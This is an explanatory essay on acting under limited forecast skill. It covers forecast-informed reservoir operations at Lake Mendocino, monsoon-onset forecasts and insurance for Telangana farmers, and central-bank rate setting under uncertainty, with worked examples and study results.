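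Sonoma Water also runs a more elaborate test at least once a day in winter and spring, and several times a day during big storms. It starts from an ensemble of about 60 possible river flows over the next 15 days. A computer adds each one to the lake as if the dam released nothing, and calculates the share that would push storage above 111,000 acre-feet. If that share exceeds a set limit, which depends on the lead time, the computer works out the release that would bring it back within the limit. Sonoma Water recommends that release to the Corps. The committee wrote that the tool would "inform (but not control)" operations, so a Corps operator who distrusts a mild forecast can release water anyway.

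The extra water is safe to hold only if operators can get rid of it before a storm arrives. Five days are 432,000 seconds, so the release rate they need is

11,650 × 43,560 ÷ 432,000 ≈ 1,175 cubic feet per second.

The dam can release water much faster than that. The *Water Control Plan (WCP) Alternative Analysis* (2020), by the engineering firm HDR, simulated the dam and found that releases peak at about 4,000 cubic feet per second in floods of a size that comes once in five or ten years. At that rate, the extra water would be gone in a day and a half.

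But the water also has to pass the towns downstream before the storm reaches them. Jasperse and colleagues give travel times for the river. At 2,000 cubic feet per second, water takes about 51 hours to reach Guerneville, which has flooded many times. Releasing 11,650 acre-feet at that rate takes about 70 hours, so the last of it would pass Guerneville after 121 hours, almost exactly five days. At 4,000 the whole operation would take about 78 hours. In general, the extra water V that operators can safely hold is

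V ≤ (R − I) × (T − d),

where R is the fastest release the river can take, I is the inflow that arrives in the meantime, T is the lead time over which the forecast has skill, and d is the time the water takes to pass the towns. The permitted 11,650 acre-feet meets this condition. Filling all 48,100 acre-feet of flood space would not, because emptying it in five days would take about 4,850 cubic feet per second even with no inflow and no allowance for travel time.

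Operators take a risk only if they can undo it within the range where the forecast has skill. A five-day forecast is therefore enough to manage a whole winter. In December nobody can predict February's storms, but operators only need to know whether a large storm will arrive in the next few days, and they get a new forecast every day. Replanning daily in this way is a form of receding-horizon control. Releasing water can't be undone, though, because it flows to the Pacific and the next storm may not come to replace it.

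The two possible forecast errors have very different consequences. After a false alarm, operators lose the extra water, which the old rule would have made them release anyway. If they have drawn the lake below the old limit, they also lose some of the normal supply, so the 2020 trial required Sonoma Water's approval before drawing it that low. If the forecast misses a storm, the lake has less room for the flood.

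The forecasts have been fairly good at this range. Jasperse and colleagues found that forecasts of a single day's inflow accounted for 84% of the variation one day ahead and 53% five days ahead. Forecasts of the five-day total accounted for 83%, because a storm that arrives half a day late barely changes the total. These percentages somewhat overstate the forecasts' skill, since many winter days are dry and easy to predict. The forecasts also tended to underestimate the largest inflows, which is the dangerous kind of error. But errors of more than 10,000 acre-feet over five days were rare, and a lake holding 80,050 acre-feet still has 36,450 acre-feet of empty space.

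### Whether fifteen days are better than five

Jasperse and colleagues compared the old rule with four ways of using forecasts. They replayed the weather from 1985 to 2017 with the forecasts that the National Weather Service's current methods would have given at the time, and added eight invented floods of a size expected once in 200 or 500 years. They used sixteen measures, covering flooding, spills over the dam, water supply, river flows for fish, hydropower, campground access and the number of gate changes.

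The table shows the main results. The storage column gives the modelled rise in the lake's median storage on 10 May, the end of the refill season. The last column, from HDR, gives the peak flow over the spillway in a flood expected once a century.

| Plan | Forecast | Winter limit (acre-feet) | Gain in 10 May storage | Spill in a 100-year flood (cubic feet per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | None | 68,400 | – | 2,940 |
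| Ensemble, no seasonal limit | 15-day ensemble | None | 27% | 1,133 |
| Ensemble with limit | 15-day ensemble | 80,050 | 15% | 618 |
| Ensemble with limit, early refill | 15-day ensemble | 80,050 | 20% | 602 |
| Five-day forecast, early refill | Single 5-day forecast | 79,400 | 18% | 1,160 |

The nine-point gap between the 27% and 18% plans reflects more than ten extra days of forecast, because the 27% plan also had no seasonal limit and could hold far more water. The fairest comparison is between the last two plans, which have nearly the same limit, both start refilling in mid-February, and differ by two points.

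That small gap makes sense. If operators can release the extra water in under five days, a warning ten days ahead rarely changes what they do. The ensemble also has little skill at that range, where its forecasts move closer to the base rate.

A longer forecast matters more when operators hold more water. Under the plan with no seasonal limit, the lake could rise to 111,000 acre-feet in midwinter, 42,600 above the old limit. Releasing that extra water at 4,000 cubic feet per second takes 5.4 days, so the operators would have to act on the less reliable part of the forecast. The plan still did better than the old rule on most flood measures, but not in every storm. In one of HDR's four 500-year floods, the lake spilled for 22 hours under this plan, compared with 7 under the old rule and none under the two ensemble plans with a limit.

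Those two plans also spilled about half as much as the five-day plan in the 100-year flood. The longer forecast may therefore help more with rare floods than with water supply. It may not explain the whole difference, because the ensemble plans could lower the lake as far as necessary before a storm, while the five-day plan could lower it only to 10,000 acre-feet below the old limit.

None of the plans changed downstream flooding much. Flood damage along the river averaged $15.2 million a year under the old rule and between $14.9 million and $15.2 million under the others. Lake Mendocino and a second reservoir, Lake Sonoma, together catch runoff from only 15% of the land above Guerneville, so most floodwater there never passes through either dam.

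The committee preferred the ensemble plan with a limit and early refill, and estimated its benefits at $9.4 million a year. The rules that the Corps drafted in 2025 use the single five-day forecast instead. On these figures, that choice gives up very little water.

### What happened in the trials

The Corps approved a first full trial for the winter of 2018–19, which was wet. Operators kept extra water after the early storms and released it when forecasts showed more storms coming. In mid-March the lake held nearly 10,000 acre-feet more than the old rule would have allowed. The difference had disappeared by early April, but this didn't matter because water was plentiful.

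In late February of that winter, an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air that carries rain in from the Pacific, stalled over the basin. The forecasts had not predicted this, so operators had less warning than usual. They still kept the lake below the spillway, and flows at Hopland, the first flood-prone town downstream, exceeded the minor flood level no more often than in a simulation of the old rule. But the Corps became more cautious and was reluctant to add the early refill to the next year's trial.

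The winter of 2019–20 was the kind in which the committee had hoped to use the method. All three of its atmospheric rivers arrived before mid-December, and February had no rain. The Lake Mendocino FIRO Steering Committee's *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (2021), a summary of the larger study, reports that the lake ended the winter with over 11,000 acre-feet (about 20%) more water than it would have had without forecasts, in a year with 38% of average precipitation. About 5,000 acre-feet of the gain came through the tunnel from the Eel River during the dry weather, and would have gone on to the sea under the old rule. According to Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations*, the extra water probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021.

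In January 2023, by contrast, storms had filled much of the lake's flood space, but the river below the dam was already at or near flood stage. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2023) announced large releases only when conditions downstream were improving. During a big storm, operators may be able to release very little water safely, so they have to release the extra water before the storm begins.

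In October 2025 the Corps signed a new manual for the dam that includes the method. It was the first change to the flood rules in the dam's 66 years, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). Sonoma Water says the new rules increased storage by 20% in the first year, but does not give the baseline. It equates the gain with the water use of 45,000 households, about twice the number that the committee gave for a similar percentage in 2020, so the two percentages probably have different baselines. Forecasts can help operators keep more winter water, but the lake can still fall a long way by autumn. By November 2026 it was more than 7 feet lower than a year earlier, and the Corps had closed both boat ramps, according to The Mendocino Voice's *Army Corps closes both Lake Mendocino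 boat ramps as water drops* (2026).

### How strong the evidence is

Nobody can observe how much water the lake would have held under the old rule, so every estimate of the gain depends on a simulation. For 2020 this is a minor worry, because the old rule is simple and would have required the operators to release the water.

The forecasts' share of the gain is less clear. In a dry winter, any rule with a higher limit would have saved the same water, even one that used no forecasts. I think the forecasts helped mainly in wet winters such as 2018–19, when operators had to empty the extra space in time. The 2020 study didn't include a plan with a higher limit and no forecast, which would have separated the effect of the forecasts from that of the higher limit.

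The record is also too short to say much about rare floods. The operators had seven winters of trials and one under the new manual. The chance of seeing at least one 50-year flood in eight years is

1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%,

so eight winters without a disaster would be likely even if the method handled such floods badly. The case for safety therefore rests mostly on simulations of 33 years of weather and the eight invented floods. Jasperse and colleagues also simulated two large storms in quick succession, from the winter of 2005–06, since operators might not empty the lake between them. The results matched the rest of the study.

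The basin is unusually suited to this approach. Atmospheric rivers cause nearly all its floods, and they can stretch across half the Pacific, so forecasters can spot them in advance. Winter rain forecasts on the West Coast tend to be the most skilful in the United States, probably because large weather fronts bring the rain. Where thunderstorms cause the floods, T in the formula above would be much shorter, and operators could safely hold less extra water. Jasperse and colleagues say their conclusions apply only to Lake Mendocino.

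Results from other dams are still limited. Lake Sonoma, in the same river basin, has had smaller trials since 2023 and stored 8% more water, and Sonoma Water hopes for a new manual there by 2030. The Corps's 2019 manual for Folsom Dam, near Sacramento, also uses forecasts of inflow up to five days ahead. Engineers are still assessing whether the method would work at Prado, in southern California, at Oroville and several other California dams, and at Howard Hanson Dam in Washington. The Western States Water Council's *WSWC FIRO Congratulations Letter* adds that a study of dams in Oregon is being planned.

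## Indian farmers who must plant before the rains can be forecast

A farmer in central India has to buy cotton seed and hire labour weeks before anyone can forecast the season's weather day by day, and cannot easily reverse those decisions. The operators of Lake Mendocino, by contrast, can release extra water within the range of a good forecast.

In the state of Telangana, about 80% of the year's rain falls during the summer monsoon. The monsoon usually arrives in early to mid June, but the date varies with a standard deviation of about 20 days. A late start shortens the growing season. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, estimate from Indian district records that a three-week delay lowers rice yields by 2% to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2% to 8.6%. The losses remain after accounting for total rainfall.

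Suppose cotton earns a farmer 100 if the rains come on time and loses 20 if they come late, while a hardier crop earns 30 either way. If the rains are late in half of all years, cotton earns 40 on average, but a farmer without savings may be unable to bear a loss of 20. Planting half the land with each crop earns 65 when the rains are on time and 5 when they are late, so the farmer never loses money but earns 5 a year less on average than with cotton alone.

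Farmers also act on their own guesses about the season. In May 2022, Burlig and colleagues asked farmers in Telangana when they expected the monsoon, and some expected it up to four weeks earlier than others. Almost half of the variation was between farmers in the same village. Among farmers who received no forecast, those who expected late rains invested less.

### Why the onset can be forecast weeks ahead

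The arrival of the monsoon is a change in the winds over a whole subcontinent, so, like other large patterns, it can be forecast further ahead than the rain on a particular day. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested six AI weather models in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*. When they defined onset by large-scale winds, most models beat the historical average 16 to 30 days ahead. When they defined it by local rain, most models were about two days more accurate than the average up to 15 days ahead, but roughly matched it or did worse beyond that.

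The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) forecasts the start of the monsoon about 40 days ahead. Its statistical method searches climate data from the months before the monsoon for regional tipping points that precede the rains. The forecast is a range of about nine days in which the monsoon should start.

In a back-test covering 1965 to 2015, PIK's forecast for Telangana was within a week of the true onset in 73% of years. If onset dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 days, always predicting the average date would be that close in only 27% of years. Burlig and colleagues also give a smaller standard deviation, about a week and a half, for a typical Indian district. With that figure, the average date would be within a week of the true onset about half the time, so the forecast seems to have skill either way. Back-tests tend to overstate a method's skill,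 though, because its designers already know what happened.

### The Telangana trial

Burlig and colleagues randomly assigned 250 villages to three groups. Farmers in 100 villages could buy the PIK forecast, those in 50 could buy insurance against a late monsoon, and those in the other 100 were offered neither. Prices were low enough that over 85% of farmers accepted each offer. The sample had about 1,240 households, mostly in villages with little irrigation.

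The 2022 forecast was for an average season, with rain starting between 11 and 19 June, then a dry spell until the end of the month. This is roughly what happened. Two weeks after the first survey, farmers' estimates of the onset date were off by about seven days in the forecast villages, 26% less than the error of about ten days in the control villages.

Burlig and colleagues split the farmers into thirds by when they had expected the rains. The forecast was bad news for those who had expected early rains and good news for those who had expected late rains. The table gives the main results from an earlier version of the paper, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024). Each forecast column compares farmers with control farmers who had similar expectations.

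| Outcome | Control average | Bad news | As expected | Good news | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land planted | 2.12 hectares | −22% | −3% | +21% | +8% |
| Spending on inputs | $1,443 | −9% | −4% | +31% | +18% |
| Grew a cash crop | 51% | +1.5 points | +4.5 points | +17 points | +6 points |
| Owned a non-farm business | 14% | +6 points | +1 point | −5 points | +9 points |
| Value of crops produced | $2,420 | −22% | −8% | +16% | +5% |
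| Farm profit | $971 | −$401 | −$119 | −$65 | −$150 |
| Farm profit, households without flood losses | $1,053 | −$341 | −$96 | +$498 | +$407 |

There is strong evidence that farmers changed their plans, since good and bad news had clearly different effects on land, spending and cash crops. Farmers who expected a worse season also seem to have turned to non-farm business, though this is less certain. An average over all the farmers would have hidden most of these changes, because the cuts and increases in land nearly cancel out.

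The evidence on profit is weak. Floods hit Telangana in early July, but the forecast covered only the timing of the rains. Farmers who planted more after good news from the forecast lost about $200 more in crops than similar control farmers. Their profits look much better without the flooded households, but that leaves only 554 of the 1,201 households, and Burlig and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. Excluding flooded households may also distort the comparison, since farmers who plant more have more to lose in a flood.

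Farmers in the forecast villages spent 7% more on food per person and scored 0.06 standard deviations higher on an index of consumption, assets and savings. The index result is barely significant at conventional levels, and the food result is no longer significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. The farmers who received bad news gained most on the index, even though their farm profits fell.

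A single season's profits may be the wrong test of a forecast. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that a cautious farmer may respond to an accurate forecast by buying drought-tolerant seed, which yields less on average but leaves the farmer better off because of the protection. They argue that researchers should instead check whether farmers change their decisions. This works only if farmers know how reliable the forecast is, because people also change their plans because of worthless forecasts they trust.

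### Insurance for a season nobody can foresee

The insurance in the trial paid out if the monsoon arrived at least 15 days late. The maximum payout, after a delay of 30 days, was $190, about a fifth of an average farmer's crop revenue. An insurer can set the price from old rainfall records, so insurance works even when seasonal forecasts have no skill.

In the cotton example, suppose a policy costs 20 and pays 40 when the rains are late. An insured cotton farmer then earns 80 in a good year and 0 in a bad one. The average is still 40, but the farmer no longer risks a loss. Now suppose that the farmer has no insurance but has a forecast that is right 73% of the time, whether it is for timely or late rains. The farmer plants cotton when the forecast is for timely rains and the hardy crop otherwise. The average income is

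½ × (0.73 × 100 − 0.27 × 20) + ½ × 30 = 48.8.

The forecast raises average income because the farmer can match the crop to the season. But the farmer still loses 20 in about one year in seven, when the forecast is for timely rains but the rains come late.

In the trial, insured farmers spent more on their farms and were more likely to run other businesses, but they moved into cash crops much less than farmers who received good news from the forecast. Insurance seemed to encourage mainly the farmers who expected early rains, the same group that cut back after seeing the forecast. But the differences between insured farmers with different expectations could be due to chance. The policy didn't cover floods, and insured farmers ended the season with about $400 less in net savings than the control group.

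A farmer could combine a forecast with insurance, planting more if the forecast is favourable and relying on the insurance if it turns out wrong. The insurer would have to sell the policies before the forecast came out, because otherwise farmers would buy them mainly in years when a late monsoon was likely. *The value of forecasts*, from the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, describes a project to test such combinations.

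### AI forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2024, a pilot programme sent PIK's forecast to 850,000 farmers in Telangana, according to *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* by PxD, a non-profit that gives farmers advice by phone. The next year, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The messages, updated weekly, gave the probability that the monsoon would arrive in each of the next few weeks.

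Aitken and colleagues, who built the system, first asked what farmers would know without it. A farmer who has seen no monsoon by late June knows that it is still to come, so the ordinary base rate is out of date. The chance that it arrives in a given week becomes

P(onset that week) ÷ P(onset has not happened yet).

In one region, the rains begin in the week after 26 June in 9% of years. They begin after 26 June in about 21% of years, so if they have not come by then, the chance that they start in the next week rises to 9 ÷ 21, or about 42%. Aitken and colleagues argue that a forecast should be issued only if it beats this updated base rate. The AI models on their own did not beat it beyond one week.

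The final system combines the updated base rate with rainfall forecasts from two AI models, one from Google and one from ECMWF. It can give the AI models more weight for the next week and the base rate more weight for later weeks. Farmers also need to know whether the first rain is a false start, with a dry spell to follow. Predicting this directly would take another 30 days of rainfall forecasts, which no AI model can supply. The combined system helps by giving a predicted wet spell more weight at times of year when early rains usually last.

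In tests on 2000 to 2024, the system's forecasts for the next week had errors about 15% smaller than those of the updated base rate. The advantage shrank with lead time but lasted four weeks, or three in a separate test on 1965 to 1978. Aitken and colleagues chose the regions partly because the AI models did well there, so these results may not hold for the rest of India.

The 2025 season was a good test because it was unusual. The monsoon reached the mainland eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks, and the system predicted the pause. The system was about as accurate as in a normal year, but its skill relative to the historical average was higher because that average did badly. In seven of the 28 regions that received messages, though, the local rains began before the first one went out.

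Agri Times reports that 31% to 52% of farmers adjusted their planting after the 2025 forecasts. This range is hard to interpret without a comparison group, since 57% of the control farmers in the Telangana trial had also changed their mix of crops from the year before. According to PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, PxD randomly chose 57 administrative blocks in the state of Odisha where farmers would get voice calls as well as texts, and 61 where they would get only texts. Comparing the two groups can show what the calls add, but not the effect of the forecast itself, because both groups received it.

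In May 2026, the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI forecasts of when the monsoon will arrive locally. It issues them every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead, with an error of about four days, according to Outlook Business. They cover 16 states and more than 3,000 sub-districts (Sharma (2026), *Now, get AI-enabled weather forecast from IMD*). Farmers in Telangana can get them through WhatsApp as text, pictures or voice notes (Evidence Action, *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*).

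The department's older forecast, for the monsoon's arrival in Kerala at India's southern tip, missed by about nine days that year. On 15 May it put the arrival at 26 May, five days earlier than usual (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*, 2026). The rains came about five days after the end of the forecast's four-day margin of error (Deccan Chronicle, *Monsoon*, 2026). The usual date would have missed by about four days.

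The monsoon then stalled in June. *India's monsoon has hit a pause* (Sangomla, 2026) reported that rainfall was 38% below normal nationally and 62% below in central India. We can learn little from the Kerala forecast about how well the new local forecasts did, because the monsoon's arrival date in Kerala is almost unrelated to when it arrives elsewhere in the country.

### What a wrong forecast does to trust

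A yearly forecast with 73% accuracy has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.73⁵) of being wrong at least once in five years. In an experiment described in *Weathering Climate Change*, farmers played paid games using probability forecasts like those for the next fifteen days. Those who got false alarms did worse in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecast service.

Losing some trust in a forecast after a miss is reasonable. Suppose a farmer thinks it equally likely that a forecast is right 73% of the time or only 50%. After one miss, the farmer should put the chance that the forecast is the 73% one at 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.50), or 35%. Three correct forecasts in a row would then raise it to 63%. A farmer who has seen a long record of success should react much less to a single miss.

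In Telangana, farmers' trust in the forecast rose over the season, and was no lower among those hit by the flood. But the forecast had been right about the onset, so this doesn't show what would happen to trust after a wrong forecast. Giving probabilities may help, as it did in the road-salting experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn. A farmer told of a 30% chance of late rains has less reason to feel misled when they come late.

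### Other regions and crowded markets

The Telangana results come from one season, in villages with little irrigation, and from a forecast that is unusually accurate there. Farmers received it through a crop research institute that has worked in the state for 50 years. A less trusted source or a less accurate forecast could easily have less effect. Burlig and colleagues note that the official national forecast of total rainfall is unrelated to actual rainfall in much of India. The AI system may be easier to use in regions with shorter rain records, such as East Africa, because Aitken and colleagues found that training it on fewer years of records hardly reduced its skill.

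Gains could also shrink if everyone acts on the same forecast. If a whole district plants more cotton, the price may fall and wages may rise. I. J. Good's proof that free information cannot hurt assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour in response to it, but millions of other farmers might respond to a monsoon forecast. The trial could not measure these effects on prices and wages, because it included only 5 to 10 households in villages of about 400.

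The effect on prices may be small in an average year, because some farmers plant more while others plant less. In the trial, the changes in land planted averaged about −1% across the three groups. But a forecast of a very early monsoon would be good news for most farmers, and they might all plant more at once. The effect on prices would then be largest in the unusual years when the forecast differs most from the base rate.

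## Central banks and interest rates beyond the reach of economic forecasts

A central bank raises or lowers a short-term interest rate to keep inflation near a target, which is 2% in both the United States and the United Kingdom. When the rate goes up, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. Economists usually expect the largest effect on inflation one to two years after the change. Unlike the farmers in Telangana, who could get a useful monsoon forecast before they planted, a central bank has to act long before anyone can forecast the inflation that its decision will affect.

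### How far ahead the forecasts reach

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares a decade of the Bank's forecasts with what happened and with forecasts from a simple statistical model that predicts inflation only from its own recent values. The table gives the results for consumer price inflation. The typical error is the root mean squared error in percentage points, and the skill in the last row is calculated from the row above it (for one year ahead, 1 − 1/1.2² ≈ 0.3).

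| Inflation forecasts | Current quarter | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, 2015–19 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Typical error, 2022–25 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Simple model's error ÷ Bank's error, 2015–25 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Skill relative to the simple model | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The Bank's forecasts had some skill one year ahead but none two years ahead, when a rate change has much of its effect. Forecasts of economic growth followed the same pattern. Outside forecasters did no better than the Bank.

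The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) publishes similar figures. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes the method. According to the Fed's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), forecasts made in the summer have typically missed inflation by 1.0 percentage point for the same year, 1.6 for the next year and 1.4 for the year after. Errors that stop growing suggest that the forecasts have lost their skill. Errors in forecasts of short-term interest rates keep growing, from 0.7 to 2.3 points, so forecasters find it hard to predict even what the Fed will do.

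A successful central bank would also make its own forecasts look unskilful. Suppose a bank foresees 4% inflation in two years and raises interest rates just enough to bring inflation down to its 2% target. Inflation will then miss 2% only because of events the bank did not foresee, and always predicting 2% would be as accurate as any other forecast. The small, flat errors of 2015–19 may therefore partly reflect good policy, but the errors after 2021 can't, because inflation was far from the target.

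In August 2021, the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% that winter and return to about 2% by the end of 2023. Inflation reached 10.8% in late 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. When Bank staff reran the forecast with actual energy prices, about half of the error disappeared.

The Bank of England could not have known in 2021 how far energy prices would rise, but Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) argue in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* that it reacted too slowly. Its shortest-range forecasts repeatedly missed in the same direction, by growing amounts, and a forecaster can use such a run of errors to estimate how the trend has changed.

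### Caution when the effect of the rate is uncertain

Central banks are also unsure how strongly their own rate works. Suppose inflation will be g points above target if the bank does nothing, and raising the rate by x lowers inflation by βx. The bank doesn't know β, but thinks it has mean b and variance v. The expected squared miss is

E[(g − βx)²] = (g − bx)² + vx².

The first term is the miss that the bank expects to remain after it acts. The second is the uncertainty that it creates by acting, which grows with the size of the move. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best response:

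x = bg ÷ (b² + v).

The economist William Brainard derived this result in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967). With g = 2, b = 1 and v = 0.25, the bank should raise the rate by 1.6 points instead of 2.

Suppose inflation is 2 percentage points above target, and each 1-point rise in the interest rate is equally likely to lower inflation by 0.5 or 1.5 points, for an expected effect of 1 point. Raising the rate by 2 points would leave inflation either 1 point above target or 1 point below, for an average squared miss of 1. Raising it by 1.6 points would leave inflation either 1.2 points above target or 0.4 below, for an average squared miss of 0.8.

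Central banks have reason to doubt their estimates of how interest rates affect inflation. Kanngiesser and Willems (2024), in *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at BoE*, found signs that the Bank of England had underestimated how strongly and quickly raising its rate reduces inflation, although the results of such tests can change with the years they cover.

A poor forecast of g doesn't call for this kind of caution. As long as the forecast error is unrelated to β, it adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the bank does, so the best x doesn't change. Economists call this certainty equivalence, and *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* traces it to work by Herbert Simon and Henri Theil in the 1950s. But the forecast has to be the bank's best estimate of g, so the bank should first shrink a weak forecast towards the average.

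Central bankers often cite Brainard. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, advised working out the right response as if there were no uncertainty and then doing less. He accepted that the result does not hold in every model (*The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999)). Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed until 2026, compared this approach to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine of unknown strength, according to the Banque de France.

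Caution can backfire if people expect it. The Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) describes a model of this. To illustrate with the numbers above, suppose that a shock pushes inflation 2 points above target, and that firms raise their prices further by whatever excess inflation they expect to remain after the bank acts. Firms know that a cautious bank offsets only 80% of any gap, so they raise prices until the gap reaches 2.5 points. The bank then raises the rate by 2 points, as much as it would have without caution, but inflation is still half a point above target. In a version of the model where people take time to understand the shock, the bank can be cautious at first but eventually has to make the full rise.

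### Planning for the worst plausible model

Unlike Brainard's bank, a bank under deep uncertainty doesn't know the odds of each value of β, so it cannot work out an average loss. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control, a method from engineering, to this situation. The bank chooses the policy whose largest loss across the plausible models is smallest.

Suppose the bank knows only that the rate's effect may be half or one and a half times as strong as expected. If it raises the rate by 1.6 points and the effect is weak, the squared miss is 1.44. If it raises the rate by 2 points, the squared miss is 1 in either case, so a robust bank chooses 2. It responds more strongly than Brainard's bank, even though it knows less.

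Hansen and Sargent usually let the bank keep its best model but imagine an opponent who distorts the model to do as much harm as possible. The opponent pays a penalty θ on each squared unit of distortion, which stops the bank from planning for absurd cases. In Brainard's problem with b = 1, if the opponent can add w to the gap, the bank solves

minimise over x, maximise over w: (g + w − x)² + vx² − θw².

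For any x and any θ greater than 1, the most harmful distortion is w = (g − x) ÷ (θ − 1). With θ = 2, the solution is a rate rise of about 1.78 and a distortion of about 0.22. The bank acts as if the gap were 2.22 points, so it raises the rate by more than the 1.6 it would choose if it trusted its model. As θ grows, the bank trusts the model more and the rate rise approaches 1.6.

Early studies that applied this method to monetary policy tended to recommend stronger responses, which seemed to contradict Brainard (Barlevy 2009, *Policymaking under uncertainty*). But whether the response should be stronger or weaker depends on which errors the bank guards against. Using an estimated model of the US economy, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found that a bank guarding against errors of an unspecified kind should respond more aggressively than one that trusts its model, while a bank guarding against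 the worst errors in the model's dynamics should respond less aggressively. The less aggressive policy looked much like what the Fed had done.

Ulf Söderström reached a case for stronger action in 2002 without using the worst case at all. Suppose a bank leaves inflation y points above target this year, and a fraction ρ of that carries over to next year. The expected squared miss next year is

(mean of ρ)² × y² + (variance of ρ) × y².

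The less the bank knows about ρ, the greater the loss it can expect from leaving inflation alone. In Brainard's problem, a bigger move makes the outcome more uncertain, so the bank should do less, whereas in Söderström's, inaction makes the outcome more uncertain. Uncertainty therefore doesn't always call for smaller moves, and a central bank needs to know which of its uncertainties is larger.

### When people anticipate the next decision

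The Fed and the Bank of England set their interest rates about eight times a year, using the latest data each time. This is a form of receding-horizon control, which works well for a reservoir because the river doesn't respond to the operators' plans. But firms and workers set prices and wages based on what they expect the central bank to do.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the example of a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. Once the houses are there, the government's best choice is to pay for flood defences. People foresee this, so they build. If the government could bind itself never to build defences, people would not build houses there.

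The same thing can happen with inflation. Suppose that each point of inflation people did not expect raises employment by one point, and that the bank wants employment 2 points above the level the economy can sustain. If π is inflation above target and πᵉ is what people expected it to be, the bank's loss is

π² + (π − πᵉ − 2)².

If the bank keeps a promise to hit its target, and people expect it to, π and πᵉ are both 0 and the loss is 4. But if people believe the promise, the bank can reduce its loss to 2 by allowing 1 point of extra inflation. People who understand this will not believe the promise. They will expect enough inflation that the bank has no reason to add more, which happens when π and πᵉ are both 2. The loss is then 8, with higher inflation and no gain in employment. The bank made its best choice at each step, given what people expected, but did worse than if it had been known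 in advance that it had to keep its promise.

In this example, the problem disappears if the bank stops trying to push employment above the sustainable level. Governments have tried to achieve this by giving central banks an inflation target and independence from politicians, who may want a boom before an election.

A central bank can commit in advance without a long forecast if it commits to a rule for responding to the economy. In 1993 John Taylor proposed a rule under which the Fed would raise its rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation, and adjust it for how far the economy was from its normal capacity. A bank can follow such a rule using current data, and the public can still predict how it will react. However, the value of a promise to keep the rate at a given level until a given date depends on how good the forecast for that date is.

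### Promises that outlasted their forecasts

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Fed cut its rate almost to zero and could go no further. To encourage borrowing, it began promising to keep the rate low, a practice known as forward guidance. Such a promise has the problem that Kydland and Prescott described. It works only if people believe the bank will keep the rate low after the economy recovers, when the bank may prefer to raise it.

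In August 2011 the Fed said it expected to keep its policy rate near zero at least until mid-2013. It later moved the date to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. In December 2012 it replaced the date with conditions, saying the rate would stay near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5% and the Fed expected inflation one to two years ahead to be no more than 2.5%. The first rise came in December 2015. The forecasts behind these promises were wrong, but mostly because the recovery was slower and inflation lower than expected, so the Fed had little reason to regret the promises.

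In September 2020 the Fed promised to keep the rate near zero until the economy reached maximum employment and inflation had reached 2% and was on track to go moderately above it. At the time, the median official projected inflation of 1.7% for 2021 and a rate still near zero at the end of 2023 (Federal Reserve, *Table data for charts presented with Summary of Economic Projections*, 2020). Inflation in 2021 was 5.8%. The Fed first raised the rate in March 2022, and by the end of 2023 it was 5.4% (Federal Reserve, *Summary of Economic Projections*, 2025).

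Unlike the 2012 promise, the Fed's 2020 promise set no limit on inflation, although the Fed had said in general terms that it could change course. In late 2021 inflation was far above 2%, but the Fed did not think the economy had reached maximum employment, so the promise still stood. The Reserve Bank of Australia had a similar problem. For much of 2021 it said it did not expect to raise its rate before 2024, but it raised the rate in May 2022.

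It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the promises, because officials also expected inflation to fall on its own. Following a strict rule might have led to the opposite mistake of raising rates too far. With inflation at 5.8% and the economy at normal capacity, Taylor's formula gives an interest rate of 9.7%. Inflation fell to 2.8% in 2023 with a rate little more than half as high as the formula's.

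### The Bernanke review and the use of scenarios

After its forecast errors in 2021 and 2022, the Bank of England asked former Fed chair Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) found that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate since the pandemic, by about as much as those of other major central banks. But the Bank's software was out of date, and staff relied on makeshift fixes to keep its main economic model working.

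Bernanke made 12 recommendations. He advised the Bank to rebuild its systems, have staff report and explain significant errors, and rely less on a single central forecast. He wanted it to publish alternative scenarios and drop its fan charts, which showed the uncertainty around the central forecast as widening bands. He left the question of whether the committee should publish a forecast of its own interest rate for later.

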